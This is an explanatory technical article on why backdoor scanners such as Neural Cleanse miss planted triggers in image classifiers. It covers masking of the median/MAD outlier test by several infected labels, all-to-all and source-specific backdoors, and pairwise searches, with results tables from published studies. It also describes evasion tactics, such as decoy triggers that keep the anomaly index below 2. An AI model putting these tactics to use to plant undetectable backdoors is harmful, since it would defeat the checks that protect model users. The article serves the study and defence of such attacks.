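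Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO), published in December 2025, tries to remove the advantage of these clean labels. A search for a pattern that forces a clean label can use only the class's intrinsic features, which the network normally uses to recognise the class. For the target label, the search can also use the trigger. Preventing the search from using intrinsic features should therefore make clean labels much harder to reach, while the target label should remain easy to reach.

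For a simple linear classifier, the separation is exact. It scores an input for each class by multiplying the input's features by a set of weights. Suppose a clean class's weights are a weighted sum of its own training examples, and the target's weights also include a contribution from triggered pictures of another class. If the search may use only directions perpendicular to all of a class's clean examples, it can score no higher than zero for any clean class. It can still reach a positive score for the target, through the part of the trigger's contribution that is perpendicular to the target's clean examples.

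A deep network does not separate so neatly, so CSO uses a penalty instead of a strict ban. It first uses ten clean pictures per class to learn a mask for each class over the features in the network's last convolutional layer. Each mask is trained to keep the features that the network needs to recognise that class. During trigger inversion, CSO adds a penalty if the altered pictures produce features similar to those kept by the candidate class's mask.

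*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* tests this on ten backdoored models per attack, again scanning each model five times. A detection counts only if the scanner also identifies the correct target. The attacker poisons as little data as possible while keeping a high success rate, which makes the backdoors harder to find. The table shows the results for Neural Cleanse on all-to-one backdoors, with and without CSO.

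| Data | Labels | Clean runs passed | Opaque patch found | Semi-transparent patch found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 72% → 70% | 90% → 100% | 82% → 100% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 62% → 74% | 72% → 82% | 54% → 90% |
| TinyImageNet subset | 40 | 10% → 28% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

CSO helped Neural Cleanse find more of these backdoors but did much less to prevent false alarms. On TinyImageNet, plain Neural Cleanse identified the right target in every run with an opaque patch, but it also flagged 90% of the clean runs. Its ranking of the labels was informative in these runs, but the threshold of 2 was useless for telling backdoored models from clean ones. Some triggers also remained hard to find even with CSO. On CIFAR-10, it raised the detection rate from zero to only 18% for a trigger that reduces the colour depth of the whole picture.

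False alarms fell further when CSO was combined with MMBD, a scanner that looks for the input most strongly favouring one class over its nearest rival. The share of clean runs that passed rose from 86% to 96% on CIFAR-10, from 76% to 86% on traffic signs and from 78% to 88% on TinyImageNet.

An attacker who knows about CSO could build the trigger from the target class's own features, so that suppressing those features also suppresses the trigger. In one experiment, the target was "dog" and the trigger was made of pieces of a dog's face. MMBD with CSO still detected the backdoor in at least 90% of runs, even when the trigger was strongly visible.

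### The right verdict for the wrong label

A scanner can flag an infected model and still name the wrong target. Tian and colleagues found this in models whose backdoor stays inactive until the user compresses the model to save memory. They measured how well the highest index in each model separated backdoored models from clean ones, then repeated the calculation with the true target's index. For one group of traffic-sign models, the highest index separated the two perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 1. The true target's index gave 0.2, which is worse than guessing. With ordinary backdoors, the two areas were equal or nearly equal.

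A dormant backdoor offers the search no shortcut, so its target label should not stand out. Tian and colleagues suspect that training a model for later compression changes the index by itself. If so, the perfect score reflects how they trained the models more than it reflects the backdoor. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) reports a similar mistake in one model, where Neural Cleanse flagged labels 8 and 4 although the true target was 0. In another version of the model, it flagged 0, but also 3, 4 and 8.

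Naming the wrong label matters most for repair, because the user then trains the model to ignore a pattern unrelated to the planted trigger. Repair may also fail with the right label if the reconstructed pattern is a poor match for the trigger. Lukas and Kerschbaum repaired models with patterns from Neural Cleanse, using 1% as many clean pictures as the training set contained and allowing accuracy to fall by at most two percentage points. An ordinary patch trigger still worked 13% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 83% of the time on ImageNet. When Wang and colleagues retrained their models with the reconstructed triggers, the planted ones worked at most 6.7% of the time.

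## Why does the test fail when several labels have their own triggers?

Trigger inversion works well on a separate-trigger backdoor, in which each target label has its own trigger. The program searches for one label at a time, so a backdoor for label 1 does not affect the search for label 7, and both searches find a small pattern. The test fails at the next step, when the scanner compares each label's norm with the median and MAD of the whole list, because every additional infected label changes both.

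### How outliers hide one another

Statisticians call this effect masking. Rousseeuw and Hubert illustrate it with the body and brain weights of 28 animal species, three of which are dinosaurs with heavy bodies and small brains. The classical method uses the mean and covariance to draw an ellipse that should contain 97.5% of ordinary points. The dinosaurs stretch the ellipse towards themselves, so they lie near its edge and hardly look unusual. A robust ellipse, fitted to the majority of the species, leaves all three dinosaurs outside. The opposite error is swamping, where outliers distort the fit so badly that ordinary points look like outliers.

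Robust methods are supposed to prevent both errors, and Wang and colleagues chose the MAD because it is "known to be resilient in the presence of multiple outliers". In the ten-digit example, the test flagged the one infected label, whose norm of 15 gave an index of 2.43. If the attacker trains more triggers into the same model, each for a different label, the norms of 78, 110, 70 and 120 drop, in that order, to 16, 17, 18 and 19. In the last row of the table, all ten labels are infected and their norms range from 15 to 24.

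| Infected labels | Median | MAD | Index of the label at 15 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 20 | 2.43 | infected |
| 2 | 87 | 25 | 1.94 | clean |
| 3 | 77 | 34 | 1.23 | clean |
| 4 | 72 | 51 | 0.75 | clean |
| 5 | 39.5 | 24 | 0.69 | clean |
| 10 | 19.5 | 2.5 | 1.21 | clean |

The second trigger is enough to hide the first. The median stays at 87, so the first trigger's index falls only because the MAD, the middle of the ten distances from the median, rises. It rises because the second label's distance from the median grows from 9 to 71. The third and fourth triggers also raise the MAD, and they lower the median too. With four infected labels, 1.4826 times the MAD is 75.6, which is more than the median itself, so even a trigger of size zero would have an index below 1.

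With five infected labels, the median falls in the gap between the two groups. The clean label at 135 now has an index of 2.68, which is a case of swamping, but Neural Cleanse ignores it because its norm is large. If the attacker infected nine labels and left only that one uninfected, its index would be 31, and the scanner would still pass the model as clean.

How many targets it takes to cause masking depends on which labels the attacker chooses. If his second target had been the label at 60 instead of the one at 78, the MAD would have stayed at 20 and the scanner would have flagged both targets. It could also have flagged three targets if they had been the labels at 60, 120 and 135, because the seven remaining clean norms are close together and the label at 15 has an index of 2.47. With four targets, no choice of labels in this example brings the index up to 2.

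### What the 50% breakdown point guarantees

The median and the MAD both have a breakdown value of about 50%. When the share of outliers is below that value, each estimate stays within fixed limits, whatever values the outliers take, as Rousseeuw (2019) explains in *Robust Statistics*. Those limits can be wide, so the scanner isn't guaranteed to work even when most labels are clean. With four infected labels out of ten, the MAD rises from 16 in the clean model to 51 without breaking down.

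If the median and MAD stay bounded, the test will detect any outlier that is far enough from the median, whatever the threshold. In the earlier example of five lengths, a misplaced decimal point produced a value more than a thousand MADs from the median.

Small trigger norms cannot move out like this, because a norm cannot fall below zero. In the row with three infected labels, reducing all three trigger norms to zero would raise their index only to 1.53. The guarantee also adds almost no information for data of this kind. The mask for a digit of 28 × 28 pixels has a norm between 0 and 784, so the median norm would stay within those limits even if the attacker had infected every label.

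The scanner's result depends on how far the two estimates move before they break down. Croux and Haesbroeck, in *Maxbias Curves of Robust Location Estimators based on Subranges*, point out that two estimators with the same breakdown value may behave differently at a given level of contamination. An estimator's maxbias curve gives the largest error that each level of contamination can cause. *The identification of multiple outliers* (1993) makes a similar point about complete outlier tests. It compares two families of tests that both have the highest possible breakdown point, and finds that those based on robust statistics perform better in the worst case.

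### The index at each level of contamination

The same kind of calculation shows how the anomaly index falls as the attacker infects a larger fraction of the labels. Suppose a model has a very large number of labels and a fraction ε of them are infected. Assume that the norms of the clean labels are normally distributed, and measure every norm from their mean, in units of their standard deviation. Suppose also that the norm of every infected label is 3.5 standard deviations below that mean.

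Half of all norms lie below the median. The infected labels already account for ε of that half, so the clean labels have to supply only ½ − ε. Because clean labels make up 1 − ε of the total, the share of them below the median is (½ − ε)/(1 − ε). The median therefore lies at

z = Φ⁻¹((½ − ε)/(1 − ε))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With no contamination z is 0, and it becomes more negative as ε grows.

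The MAD, here called a, is the distance from the median within which half of all norms lie. As long as the infected labels are further away than that, the clean labels have to supply the entire half:

(1 − ε) · [Φ(z + a) − Φ(z − a)] = ½

An infected label is 3.5 + z away from the median, so its index is (3.5 + z)/(1.4826 × a). The last column of the table shows how many standard deviations below the clean mean the infected labels would have to be for an index of 2.

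| Contamination | Position of the median (z) | 1.4826 × MAD | Index at 3.5 standard deviations | Distance needed for an index of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10% | −0.14 | 1.14 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 20% | −0.32 | 1.38 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 30% | −0.57 | 1.84 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 40% | −0.97 | 2.88 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

The index drops below 2 once 24% to 25% of the labels are infected, which is about half the breakdown value. Most of the drop comes from the larger MAD. When 30% of the labels are infected, the shift in the median reduces the distance from 3.5 to 2.9, and the larger MAD then divides it by 1.84.

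As more labels have their own triggers, the distance below the centre needed to flag one soon exceeds what is possible. In the clean ten-digit model, the median norm was 93 and the scaled MAD was 23.72, so a norm of zero, the lowest possible, would be 3.9 standard deviations below the centre. By this formula, if 30% of labels had triggers, a norm would have to be 4.2 standard deviations below the centre to be flagged.

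Replacing the median with another estimator of the centre would not solve the problem. Infected labels all lie on the same side of the clean ones, which is the arrangement that moves the median furthest. This largest possible shift is called the maxbias, and z is, apart from its sign, the value Rousseeuw gives for the median of normally distributed data. No other estimator of the centre that shifts along with the data when a constant is added to every value has a smaller maxbias.

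### How many infected labels Neural Cleanse could detect

Wang and colleagues measured this effect by training several independent backdoors into each of their four BadNets models. Each backdoor had a different target label, and the triggers' colour patterns did not overlap. The researchers then increased the number of infected labels until the scanner failed.

| Model | Labels | Most infected labels detected | Share of all labels |
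|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 8 | 18.6% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% |
| PubFig | 65 | 24 | 36.9% |

All four limits are well below 50%. For YouTube Face, the formula comes close to the measured value. The single infected label in the original test had an index of 3.91, and labels that far from the clean mean should drop below the threshold at about 28% contamination. For traffic signs, the formula overestimates the limit. The index of 3.65 in the published sample run implies a limit of about 26%, but the scanner already had difficulty beyond 18.6%. Both comparisons are loose because the models with several targets had different triggers, and because real clean norms don't exactly follow a normal distribution and real infected norms vary.

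Trigger inversion still reconstructed the correct trigger for every infected label, and the reconstructions looked similar to the originals. In tests of the traffic-sign model with up to 13 infected labels, the infected labels all had smaller norms than the uninfected ones. Someone looking at the sorted norms could have seen two separate groups where the anomaly index showed nothing unusual.

Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that a cautious defender inspect the reconstructed triggers by eye. This is feasible for 43 traffic signs but laborious for 1,283 faces. It also requires judgement, because clean models can produce small patterns too, such as the aeroplane that Lukas and Kerschbaum found on CIFAR-10. And if the attacker has infected every label, there are no norms from clean labels to compare with.

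A defender can also repair the model without waiting for the test's result. Wang and colleagues infected all 43 labels of the traffic-sign model, reconstructed a trigger for each, and retrained the model to ignore them. The average attack success rate fell to 2.83%, and they report similar benefits for the other models. Their filter for incoming pictures also kept working. It compares the activity of certain neurons with the activity that the reconstructed triggers cause, and it missed few triggered pictures when set to reject 5% of clean ones.

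These results narrow the fault down to the outlier test. Retraining against every label protects the user, but it does not reveal whether the supplier tampered with the model, and the user has to run a full scan and a repair even if the model is clean.

### Three hidden triggers in one picture

Later attacks with several targets also got past the scanner, though masking is not always the reason. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022) built a separate-trigger backdoor with three triggers and three targets, which they call an N-to-N backdoor. A colour picture has a red, a green and a blue channel, and each trigger is a short piece of data hidden in one of them. They hide the data by dividing the channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converting each block into frequencies, writing the data into blocks with small coefficients,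 and converting the blocks back. The change is too faint for a person to notice.

On CIFAR-10, the three triggers succeeded between 93.04% and 95.09% of the time on average, and the model's accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.26 percentage points. Neural Cleanse gave the model a maximum index of 1.65 and classified it as clean. A clean model had a maximum of 1.32.

With three infected labels out of ten, contamination is 30%, and masking could easily keep the index as low as 1.65. But Xue and colleagues also trained a version with only one target label, in which all three channels have to carry the hidden data. That model had a maximum index of 0.81, lower than the clean model's. Masking can't explain this result because there were no other infected labels, so the search must have failed to find a small enough pattern. This is probably because the L1 norm is a poor measure of changes spread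 over many pixels, as with the faint triggers described earlier. The 1.65 may therefore reflect a poor reconstruction as much as masking.

On the second dataset, ten classes from TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse did flag the N-to-N model. It identified labels 0, 2 and 7 as targets, when the true targets were 0, 1 and 2, so it found two of the three despite 30% contamination. But the patterns it reconstructed for those two looked nothing like the hidden triggers, so retraining on them might not remove the backdoor.

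*M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) describes another attack with several targets and reports that its average anomaly index always stayed below 2. In its experiments with five target classes, half the labels of a ten-class model are targets, so masking alone could produce that result. But an average index below 2 does not show whether the search found the triggers, so this result does not distinguish between the two causes either.

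### Can a model hold that many backdoors?

A defender of the outlier test could argue that an attacker could never infect enough labels to cause masking. A network has limited capacity, so too many backdoors should either lower its ordinary accuracy or stop working reliably. Wang and colleagues expected such a limit and looked for it in the same experiment.

Only one of the four models showed a limit on how many labels could have their own triggers. In the YouTube Face model, the average attack success rate dropped noticeably once more than 15.6% of the labels, or about 200, were infected. The models for digits, traffic signs and the 65 faces in PubFig could hold a trigger for every label without losing classification accuracy.

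Guo, Li and Liu (2021) rely on the YouTube Face result to defend their own scanner, *AEVA*, which is designed for users who can see only the label a model returns, not its probabilities or weights. For each label, AEVA estimates the small changes that would push pictures of other classes towards that label. It then measures how strongly those changes concentrate on a single point, because a backdoor tends to concentrate them where the trigger would be, and compares the labels using the MAD, with a threshold of 4. In a test on 60 CIFAR-10 models with a small trigger for each infected label, it identified at least 78.3% of the models correctly when fewer than three labels were infected. Guo and colleagues attribute its failures with three or more infected labels to the MAD.

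They acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this weakness, but argue that the attack would work only on datasets with few labels, such as CIFAR-10. They cite the YouTube Face result and their own experiment on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. When they infected more than 14 labels, accuracy fell to 57.61% or less, about three percentage points below a normal model, while every trigger still worked at least 97.12% of the time.

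A three-point loss of accuracy does little to protect a user, who has no clean model to compare with and so cannot tell that accuracy should have been higher. A single ordinary backdoor can lower accuracy nearly as much. In Wang and colleagues' original tests, the one in the PubFig model lowered it by 2.62 points. The 14-label experiment shows that extra backdoors lower accuracy, but 14 is only 7% of the 200 labels, far fewer than an attacker would need for the backdoors to hide one another.

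The evidence goes against the capacity argument for models with fewer classes. To exceed the measured limits, an attacker would need to infect four labels in the digit model, nine in the traffic sign model and 25 in the PubFig model, and all three models could hold more infected labels than that. In *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, a CIFAR-10 model with five target classes had an accuracy of 93.32% and an attack success rate of 99.72%.

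The argument is stronger for models with very many classes, because masking takes more triggers as the number of labels grows. On YouTube Face, an attacker would have to infect more than 375 labels to escape the scanner, but the triggers would start to become unreliable after about 200. That limit may be specific to this network, which had 1,283 labels but only 160 neurons in its second-to-last layer. A larger network might hold more triggers. Wang and colleagues also report only the average success rate. An attacker who cares about one target could try to keep that trigger reliable and use the others as decoys, which would only need to lower the norms of their labels.

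An attacker who adds triggers has to poison more data. Xue and colleagues had to poison 10% of the training set for three targets, compared with 3% for the version with one target. This increase matters much less to a supplier who trains the whole model than to someone who can slip only a few pictures into another person's dataset.

Wang and colleagues' other reason for expecting few infected labels was that an attacker would not risk discovery by planting many backdoors. More backdoors do raise the chance of being caught if the defender inspects every reconstructed trigger. But if the defender relies on the anomaly index, backdoors make discovery less likely once there are enough of them, so an attacker who knows how the scanner works has a reason to add more.

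## Why does one trigger with many targets leave no small trigger to find?

In a model with several separate triggers, Neural Cleanse reconstructs the triggers correctly but does not flag them as outliers. When one trigger has many targets, it fails earlier, at the reconstruction step, because the attacker has not planted a pattern that sends every class to the same label.

### What the trigger does for a single label

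One example is the digit classifier whose trigger shifts each prediction to the next digit. When the scanner tests label 7, it looks for a pattern that makes the model classify the other nine digits as 7s. The attacker's trigger does this only for the 6s. If all digits are equally common, it works on one in nine of those pictures, or 11%, while Neural Cleanse requires 99%. With 43 equally common traffic signs, the share would be one in 42, or 2.4%.

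The trigger helps the search even less if the scanner's clean pictures include 7s. A perfectly accurate model labels a tenth of these pictures 7 before anyone adds a pattern. When the attacker's trigger is added, the model labels the 6s as 7s and the 7s as 8s, so the share labeled 7 is still a tenth, the same as with a blank mask.

The program would therefore reject the trigger even if it found it. If the mask shrank to the trigger alone, the success rate would fall to about 11%, and the program would let the mask grow again.

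The inequality behind Neural Cleanse, that δ(all→t) is no larger than the trigger, breaks down for the same reason. An all-to-all trigger guarantees a small change for just one source class. A pattern that works on all nine classes must also work on the eight that the trigger sends elsewhere, so

δ(all→t) ≥ δ(other eight→t)

The attacker has done nothing to make the right-hand side small. The search has to move those eight classes as it would in a clean model, by covering enough of the picture to outweigh the features of the digit. Including the trigger in the pattern may make this harder, since the trigger pushes a 1 towards label 2 when the search has to push it towards 7. Each label's norm should therefore stay close to its clean value, although poisoned training could change the norms in other ways.

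Lowering the required success rate would not solve the problem. The scanner would have to lower it to 11% to accept the attacker's trigger, and a small pattern might reach that rate on a clean model by turning only one similar digit into the candidate label, such as 4s into 9s. Wang and colleagues found that detection was not sensitive to the exact rate, but their trigger worked on every class.

### What happens with two targets

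Suppose the trigger sends the digits 0 to 4 to label 7 and the digits 5 to 9 to label 2. Each target receives five of the nine other digits, or 56% of their pictures. The search for label 7 still has to move the 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s to 7, because the trigger sends them to 2.

The trigger might make the search somewhat easier, because the program could combine it with a pattern that redirects the remaining four digits. But a moderate reduction in the norm would not be enough for the scanner to flag a target. Suppose the two targets in the ten-digit example are the labels with clean norms of 96 and 78, and the trigger halves these to 48 and 39. The median is then 87 and the MAD is 25, so the lower target has an index of only 1.29. The scanner would flag that target only if its norm were below about 13.

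An uneven split gives the scanner a better chance. If the trigger sent eight digits to label 7 and the other two elsewhere, it would move 89% of the pictures that the search for label 7 has to move. That is still short of 99%, but only one digit would be left for the search to move to label 7 some other way.

### All norms small or all norms large

The anomaly index cannot distinguish a model with ten separate triggers from a model with one all-to-all trigger. In the earlier example with ten infected labels, the norms ranged from 15 to 24 and the lowest label had an index of 1.21. With a single all-to-all trigger, the norms would stay near their clean values of 60 to 135, and the lowest label would have an index of about 1.39. Neural Cleanse passes both models as clean because the norms are all small in the first and all large in the second.

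A defender who distrusts the index can still repair the first model by retraining it against all ten reconstructed patterns, as Wang and colleagues did with all 43 traffic signs. The second model's reconstructed patterns are ordinary perturbations like those in a clean model, so there is little reason to expect that retraining against them would teach the model to ignore the trigger.

The defender can't detect the backdoor from the success rate of the reconstructed patterns either. In Jindal and colleagues' experiments with CLIP, the patterns that Neural Cleanse produced worked more than 99% of the time in both clean and backdoored models, so any difference has to be in the norm. For an all-to-all backdoor, the defender would get a working pattern for every label and no sign that the search had missed the trigger.

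### Measured norms with one to ten targets

Wang, Tian and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse against All-to-X backdoors in November 2025. They trained ResNet18 networks, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and poisoned 5% of the training data. The trigger was a white square of 3 × 3 pixels. With ten targets, it shifted each class's label to the next class. With two, five and eight targets, they mapped classes to targets at random.

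When only one label was a target, its norm was far lower than those of the other labels. Wang, Tian and colleagues report that with more targets, all labels had similar norms and the scanner classified the models as clean.

The models with two and five targets are the most informative, because at least half of their labels are not targets. If the search had found the trigger for the target labels, the norms for those labels would have formed a separate low group. Similar norms in the ten-target model are less conclusive on their own, since ten small triggers would also have similar norms.

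When the scanner found a trigger, the researchers also used it to repair the model, as in the original Neural Cleanse tests. The table shows the attack's success rate before and after the repair, as the mean and standard deviation of five trials. The second column is the result of the calculation above, averaged over the targets. When there is more than one target, the calculation assumes that every class is a source.

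| Targets | Share of the other classes' pictures sent to each target | Attack success without a defence | Attack success after Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 97.4% ± 0.1 | 6.0% ± 9.2 |
| 2 | 56% | 89.2% ± 1.5 | 90.3% ± 0.6 |
| 5 | 22% | 87.6% ± 1.2 | 86.0% ± 2.2 |
| 8 | 14% | 87.4% ± 0.6 | 87.8% ± 0.5 |
| 10 | 11% | 86.7% ± 0.5 | 86.4% ± 1.5 |

Neural Cleanse usually removed the all-to-one backdoor, although the large deviation suggests that the backdoor partly survived in at least one trial. Adding a second target made the defence useless. The small deviations in the other rows make even one successful repair among the five trials unlikely. These figures do not show what would have happened if the researchers had retrained the models against all ten reconstructed patterns regardless of the verdict.

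The results were less uniform when the attacker poisoned less data. At a poisoning rate of 0.6%, Wang, Tian and colleagues found that the attack's average success rate after Neural Cleanse was 30.3% for two targets, with a standard deviation of 29.9 points, and 68.1% for ten targets, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points. They attribute the large deviations with two targets to defences that occasionally succeed.

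The experiment does not show why Neural Cleanse sometimes worked on these two-target backdoors but not on the more heavily poisoned ones. A network that has seen few poisoned pictures may have learned the trigger without fully learning which target each class maps to, which would make the backdoor more like an all-to-one attack. Or the scanner may have flagged the wrong label, and the fine-tuning may have damaged a weak backdoor anyway.

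### Other defences in the same experiment

Five other defences also did worse with several targets, though not all in the same pattern. Fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that seem to serve the backdoor, failed against most of the maps at 5% poisoning. But with ten targets, it cut the success rate from 86.7% to 5.8%, with a deviation of 10.1 points. It used 10,000 clean pictures, far more than most users would have. Neural Cleanse can therefore miss an all-to-all backdoor that pruning can remove, but pruning does not tell the user whether the model had a backdoor.

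Wang, Tian and colleagues also compared All-to-X attacks with separate-trigger attacks, which used patches of different intensities for different targets. After the defence, All-to-X's single trigger succeeded 5.9% of the time with two targets, 43.0% with five, 51.6% with eight and 72.5% with ten. The separate triggers succeeded less than 40% of the time at all four target counts.

This comparison tested IBD rather than Neural Cleanse. IBD identifies poisoned pictures by amplifying certain parameters of the network and checking whether its prediction stays the same. The researchers used it to pick out 1% of the training pictures, then made the model unlearn them. They explain the difference by noting that separate triggers amount to several all-to-one backdoors, each of which the network still overfits. This overfitting may make separate triggers easier for IBD to catch, but it doesn't help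 Neural Cleanse, which compares each label with the others.

### How often Neural Cleanse gave the right verdict

Xiang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on many more models when they compared their own detector, UMD, with earlier ones. They trained 20 backdoored models for each label map and dataset in the table, and ten clean models per dataset. They ran Neural Cleanse with 20 clean pictures per class and the usual threshold of 2. The table shows how often its result was correct.

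| Model | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Traffic signs (43 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | 90% |
| All-to-one | 55% | 85% |
| Some source classes, each with its own target | 20–30% | 25–35% |
| All-to-all, random map | 30% | 35% |

The third row covers two, five or eight source classes on CIFAR-10 and 20, 30 or 40 on traffic signs. These maps differ from the All-to-X maps with the same number of targets. In Xiang and colleagues' two-to-two attack, the trigger works on only two classes, so each target receives one source class, or 11% of the other classes' pictures. In the All-to-X attack with two targets, each receives about half. A two-to-two backdoor therefore helps the search for a small trigger as little as an all-to-all backdoor does, even though eight of the ten labels are not targets. Neural Cleanse detected 20% of the two-to-two models on CIFAR-10.

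On that dataset, the scanner flagged four of ten clean models (40%) and six of 20 all-to-all models (30%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but an alarm still gave no reason to suspect an all-to-all backdoor. On traffic signs, it flagged one of ten clean models and seven of 20 all-to-all models, so it may have detected a few of the backdoors.

Half of the attacks used a faint X that brightens the pixels on both diagonals of the picture, a trigger Neural Cleanse was not designed to find. The other half used a small patch with random colours. The published percentages combine the two, so if the scanner mostly missed the faint X, they understate how well it detects patches. At best, all six of the flagged all-to-all models on CIFAR-10 had patches, which would mean the scanner flagged six out of ten patch models, compared with four out of ten clean ones. On traffic signs, the same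 assumption would give seven out of ten, so the scanner could be useful against patches even if the combined figure doesn't show it.

The faint triggers cannot by themselves explain the gap between the label maps, because every row of attacks in the table contains the same mix. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse caught 17 of the 20 all-to-one models, so it caught at least seven with the faint X. Its detection rate fell from 85% to 35% when the attacker used the all-to-all map.

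### Do all-to-all backdoors have small triggers?

*DeBackdoor* gives the masking explanation, arguing that scanners based on outlier detection fail against all-to-all attacks because many classes are infected, which lets a search find small triggers for more than one label. This seems to contradict the measured norms, because in Wang, Tian and colleagues' models the search found no unusually small trigger for any label once there were several targets.

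The number of triggers does not explain the disagreement. Wang, Tian and colleagues used one white square for every class, and each of the two all-to-all attacks in *DeBackdoor* also uses one fixed method of altering pictures for all classes. WaNet warps each picture slightly, and LIRA adds faint noise.

Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on pictures from all classes at once. To find all-to-all backdoors, *DeBackdoor* searches on pictures from a single source class. If that class is 6, the attacker's trigger works on every picture in the search, sending them all to label 7. A search on 5s would find the same trigger for label 6. Repeating this for all ten digits would produce a small trigger for every label, although the attacker planted only one.

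| Backdoor | Search on pictures of all classes | Search on pictures of one source class |
|---|---|---|
| Separate triggers | a small trigger for every target label | a small trigger for every target label |
| One all-to-all trigger | no small trigger | a small trigger for the one label to which that class goes |

*DeBackdoor*'s results fit this account. The paper scores the best trigger in each model by a smoothed version of the attack success rate. For all-to-all WaNet backdoors, the average score was between 97.8% and 99.7% on three datasets, compared with 28.8% to 48.1% for clean models. For LIRA, it was between 59.3% and 97.5%, compared with 10.2% to 16.0% for clean models. These scores measure how well a trigger works, not its norm, so they cannot conflict with the norms that Wang, Tian and colleagues measured.

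The explanation in *DeBackdoor*, that small triggers hide one another, is misleading for scanners that search across all classes. It is correct if each label has its own trigger, and it would also apply to an outlier test that searched one source class at a time. But when Neural Cleanse scans a model with a single all-to-all trigger, those small triggers never appear among the triggers it finds. A better estimate of the median and MAD could therefore help with separate triggers but not with this backdoor, because the norms contain no hidden group of small values.

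### Are these attacks too weak to matter?

All-to-all backdoors work often enough that defenders shouldn't ignore them. With 5% of the data poisoned, Wang, Tian and colleagues' next-class attack succeeded 86.7% of the time, about 11 percentage points less often than the all-to-one attack. The trigger was nearly as reliable as the normal predictions of clean models of the same type, which classified 91.7% of ordinary pictures correctly.

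On traffic signs, Xiang and colleagues measured an average success rate of 94.44% for all-to-all patch triggers across ten models, with a low of 93.37%. The models averaged 98.14% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 98.46% for models without a backdoor, so a user who checked accuracy would have no reason to reject them.

Success depends more on how much data the attacker can poison. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the all-to-all attack failed more than half the time. At 0.5%, which is 250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, Wang, Tian and colleagues measured a success rate of 75.9% with an ordinary next-class map.

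All-to-all attacks do not work with every trigger and dataset. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, Xiang and colleagues found that patch triggers mostly failed when eight or all ten classes had their own targets. They left those attacks out of their comparison. An all-to-all attack using the faint X still succeeded 82.31% of the time on average, in models with 88.17% accuracy.

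An all-to-all trigger also gives the attacker less control over each picture. With an all-to-one backdoor, he can make the model read any sign as a speed-limit sign, while an all-to-all trigger works this way only on the class he assigned to that label during training. That is enough if he wants cars to misread stop signs and chooses the map accordingly. The success rates above come from random or next-class maps. Wang, Tian and colleagues show that an attacker can usually raise these rates by grouping similar classes and sending each group to a very different target.

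## Does testing every pair of classes catch source-specific backdoors?

A scanner can fail to find a small trigger for a source-specific backdoor even when the backdoor has a single target label. Suppose the trigger makes a digit classifier classify 1s as 7s and has no effect on other digits. When the scanner tests label 7, the search rejects the planted trigger because it works on only one of the other nine digits, as with an all-to-all backdoor.

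The trigger's size limits only δ(1→7), the smallest change that turns 1s into 7s. A pattern that works on all nine digits has to work on the most resistant of them, so

δ(all→7) ≥ the largest of the nine values δ(s→7)

The attacker has lowered only one of those nine values, so label 7 should keep roughly the norm it would have in a clean model.

### How often Neural Cleanse misses these backdoors

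In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran the original Neural Cleanse code on 1,376 traffic-sign models. Each had one target label and a trigger meant to work on only one of the 43 classes. The scanner flagged the true target in 89 models (6.5%). It also flagged 3,096 of the 57,792 labels that were not targets (5.4%), so a target label was only slightly more likely to be flagged than any other. Only 2.8% of the flagged labels were real targets, compared with 2.3% expected from picking labels at random.

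The scanner flagged 2.3 labels per model on average, so it may have reported many of these models as backdoored. But the labels it flagged were nearly always the wrong ones, and a user who relied on them to repair the model would probably have left the backdoor in place.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) made a more controlled comparison in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*. They trained groups of 25 CIFAR-10 models with a faint chessboard pattern as the trigger. Neural Cleanse, with its usual size penalty, found the target in every model when all nine other classes were sources, but in only four of the 25 when automobiles were the only source. Both groups used the same network and kind of trigger, so the smaller number of source classes probably caused the drop.

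This version of Neural Cleanse accepted patterns that worked on 80% of the pictures, so the 99% requirement does not explain the missed backdoors. Measuring size by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, raised the detection rate to 64%, but the scanner then also flagged 28% of clean models. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) states more generally that a search over all non-target classes fails when most of those classes are not sources.

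### A separate search for every pair

Wang and colleagues proposed running one search for each pair of classes, using only pictures from the source class, and applying the same outlier test to the norms from all the pairs. The bound holds again for the pair (1, 7), because the planted trigger works on nearly every picture in that search.

They tested this on one digit-recognition model with one attacked pair and report that both detection and repair succeeded, but they don't give the norms or the index. Testing one backdoored model can show that the search finds the trigger, but not how often the test would flag clean models, which proved to be the harder problem.

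Wang and colleagues note that searching all pairs multiplies the computation by N, the number of labels. They say a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the factor to log N, but they don't describe or test one. The obvious version would search for a trigger on half the source classes at a time and keep splitting the half that gives a small trigger. That would not work for a one-to-one backdoor, because the first search would still need a trigger that moves several classes the backdoor does not affect.

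### How the pairwise detector works

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis turned the idea into a complete detector. Their trigger is a perturbation v that the program adds to every pixel, where Neural Cleanse pastes a pattern over part of the picture. For each source class s and target t, they want to

minimise d(v), subject to: at least a share π of the pictures x from class s satisfy f([x + v]) = t

Here d(v) is the size of the perturbation, usually its L2 norm. The square brackets denote clipping each pixel to its permitted range, and f is the label the model returns. The target misclassification rate, π, is set to 0.8.

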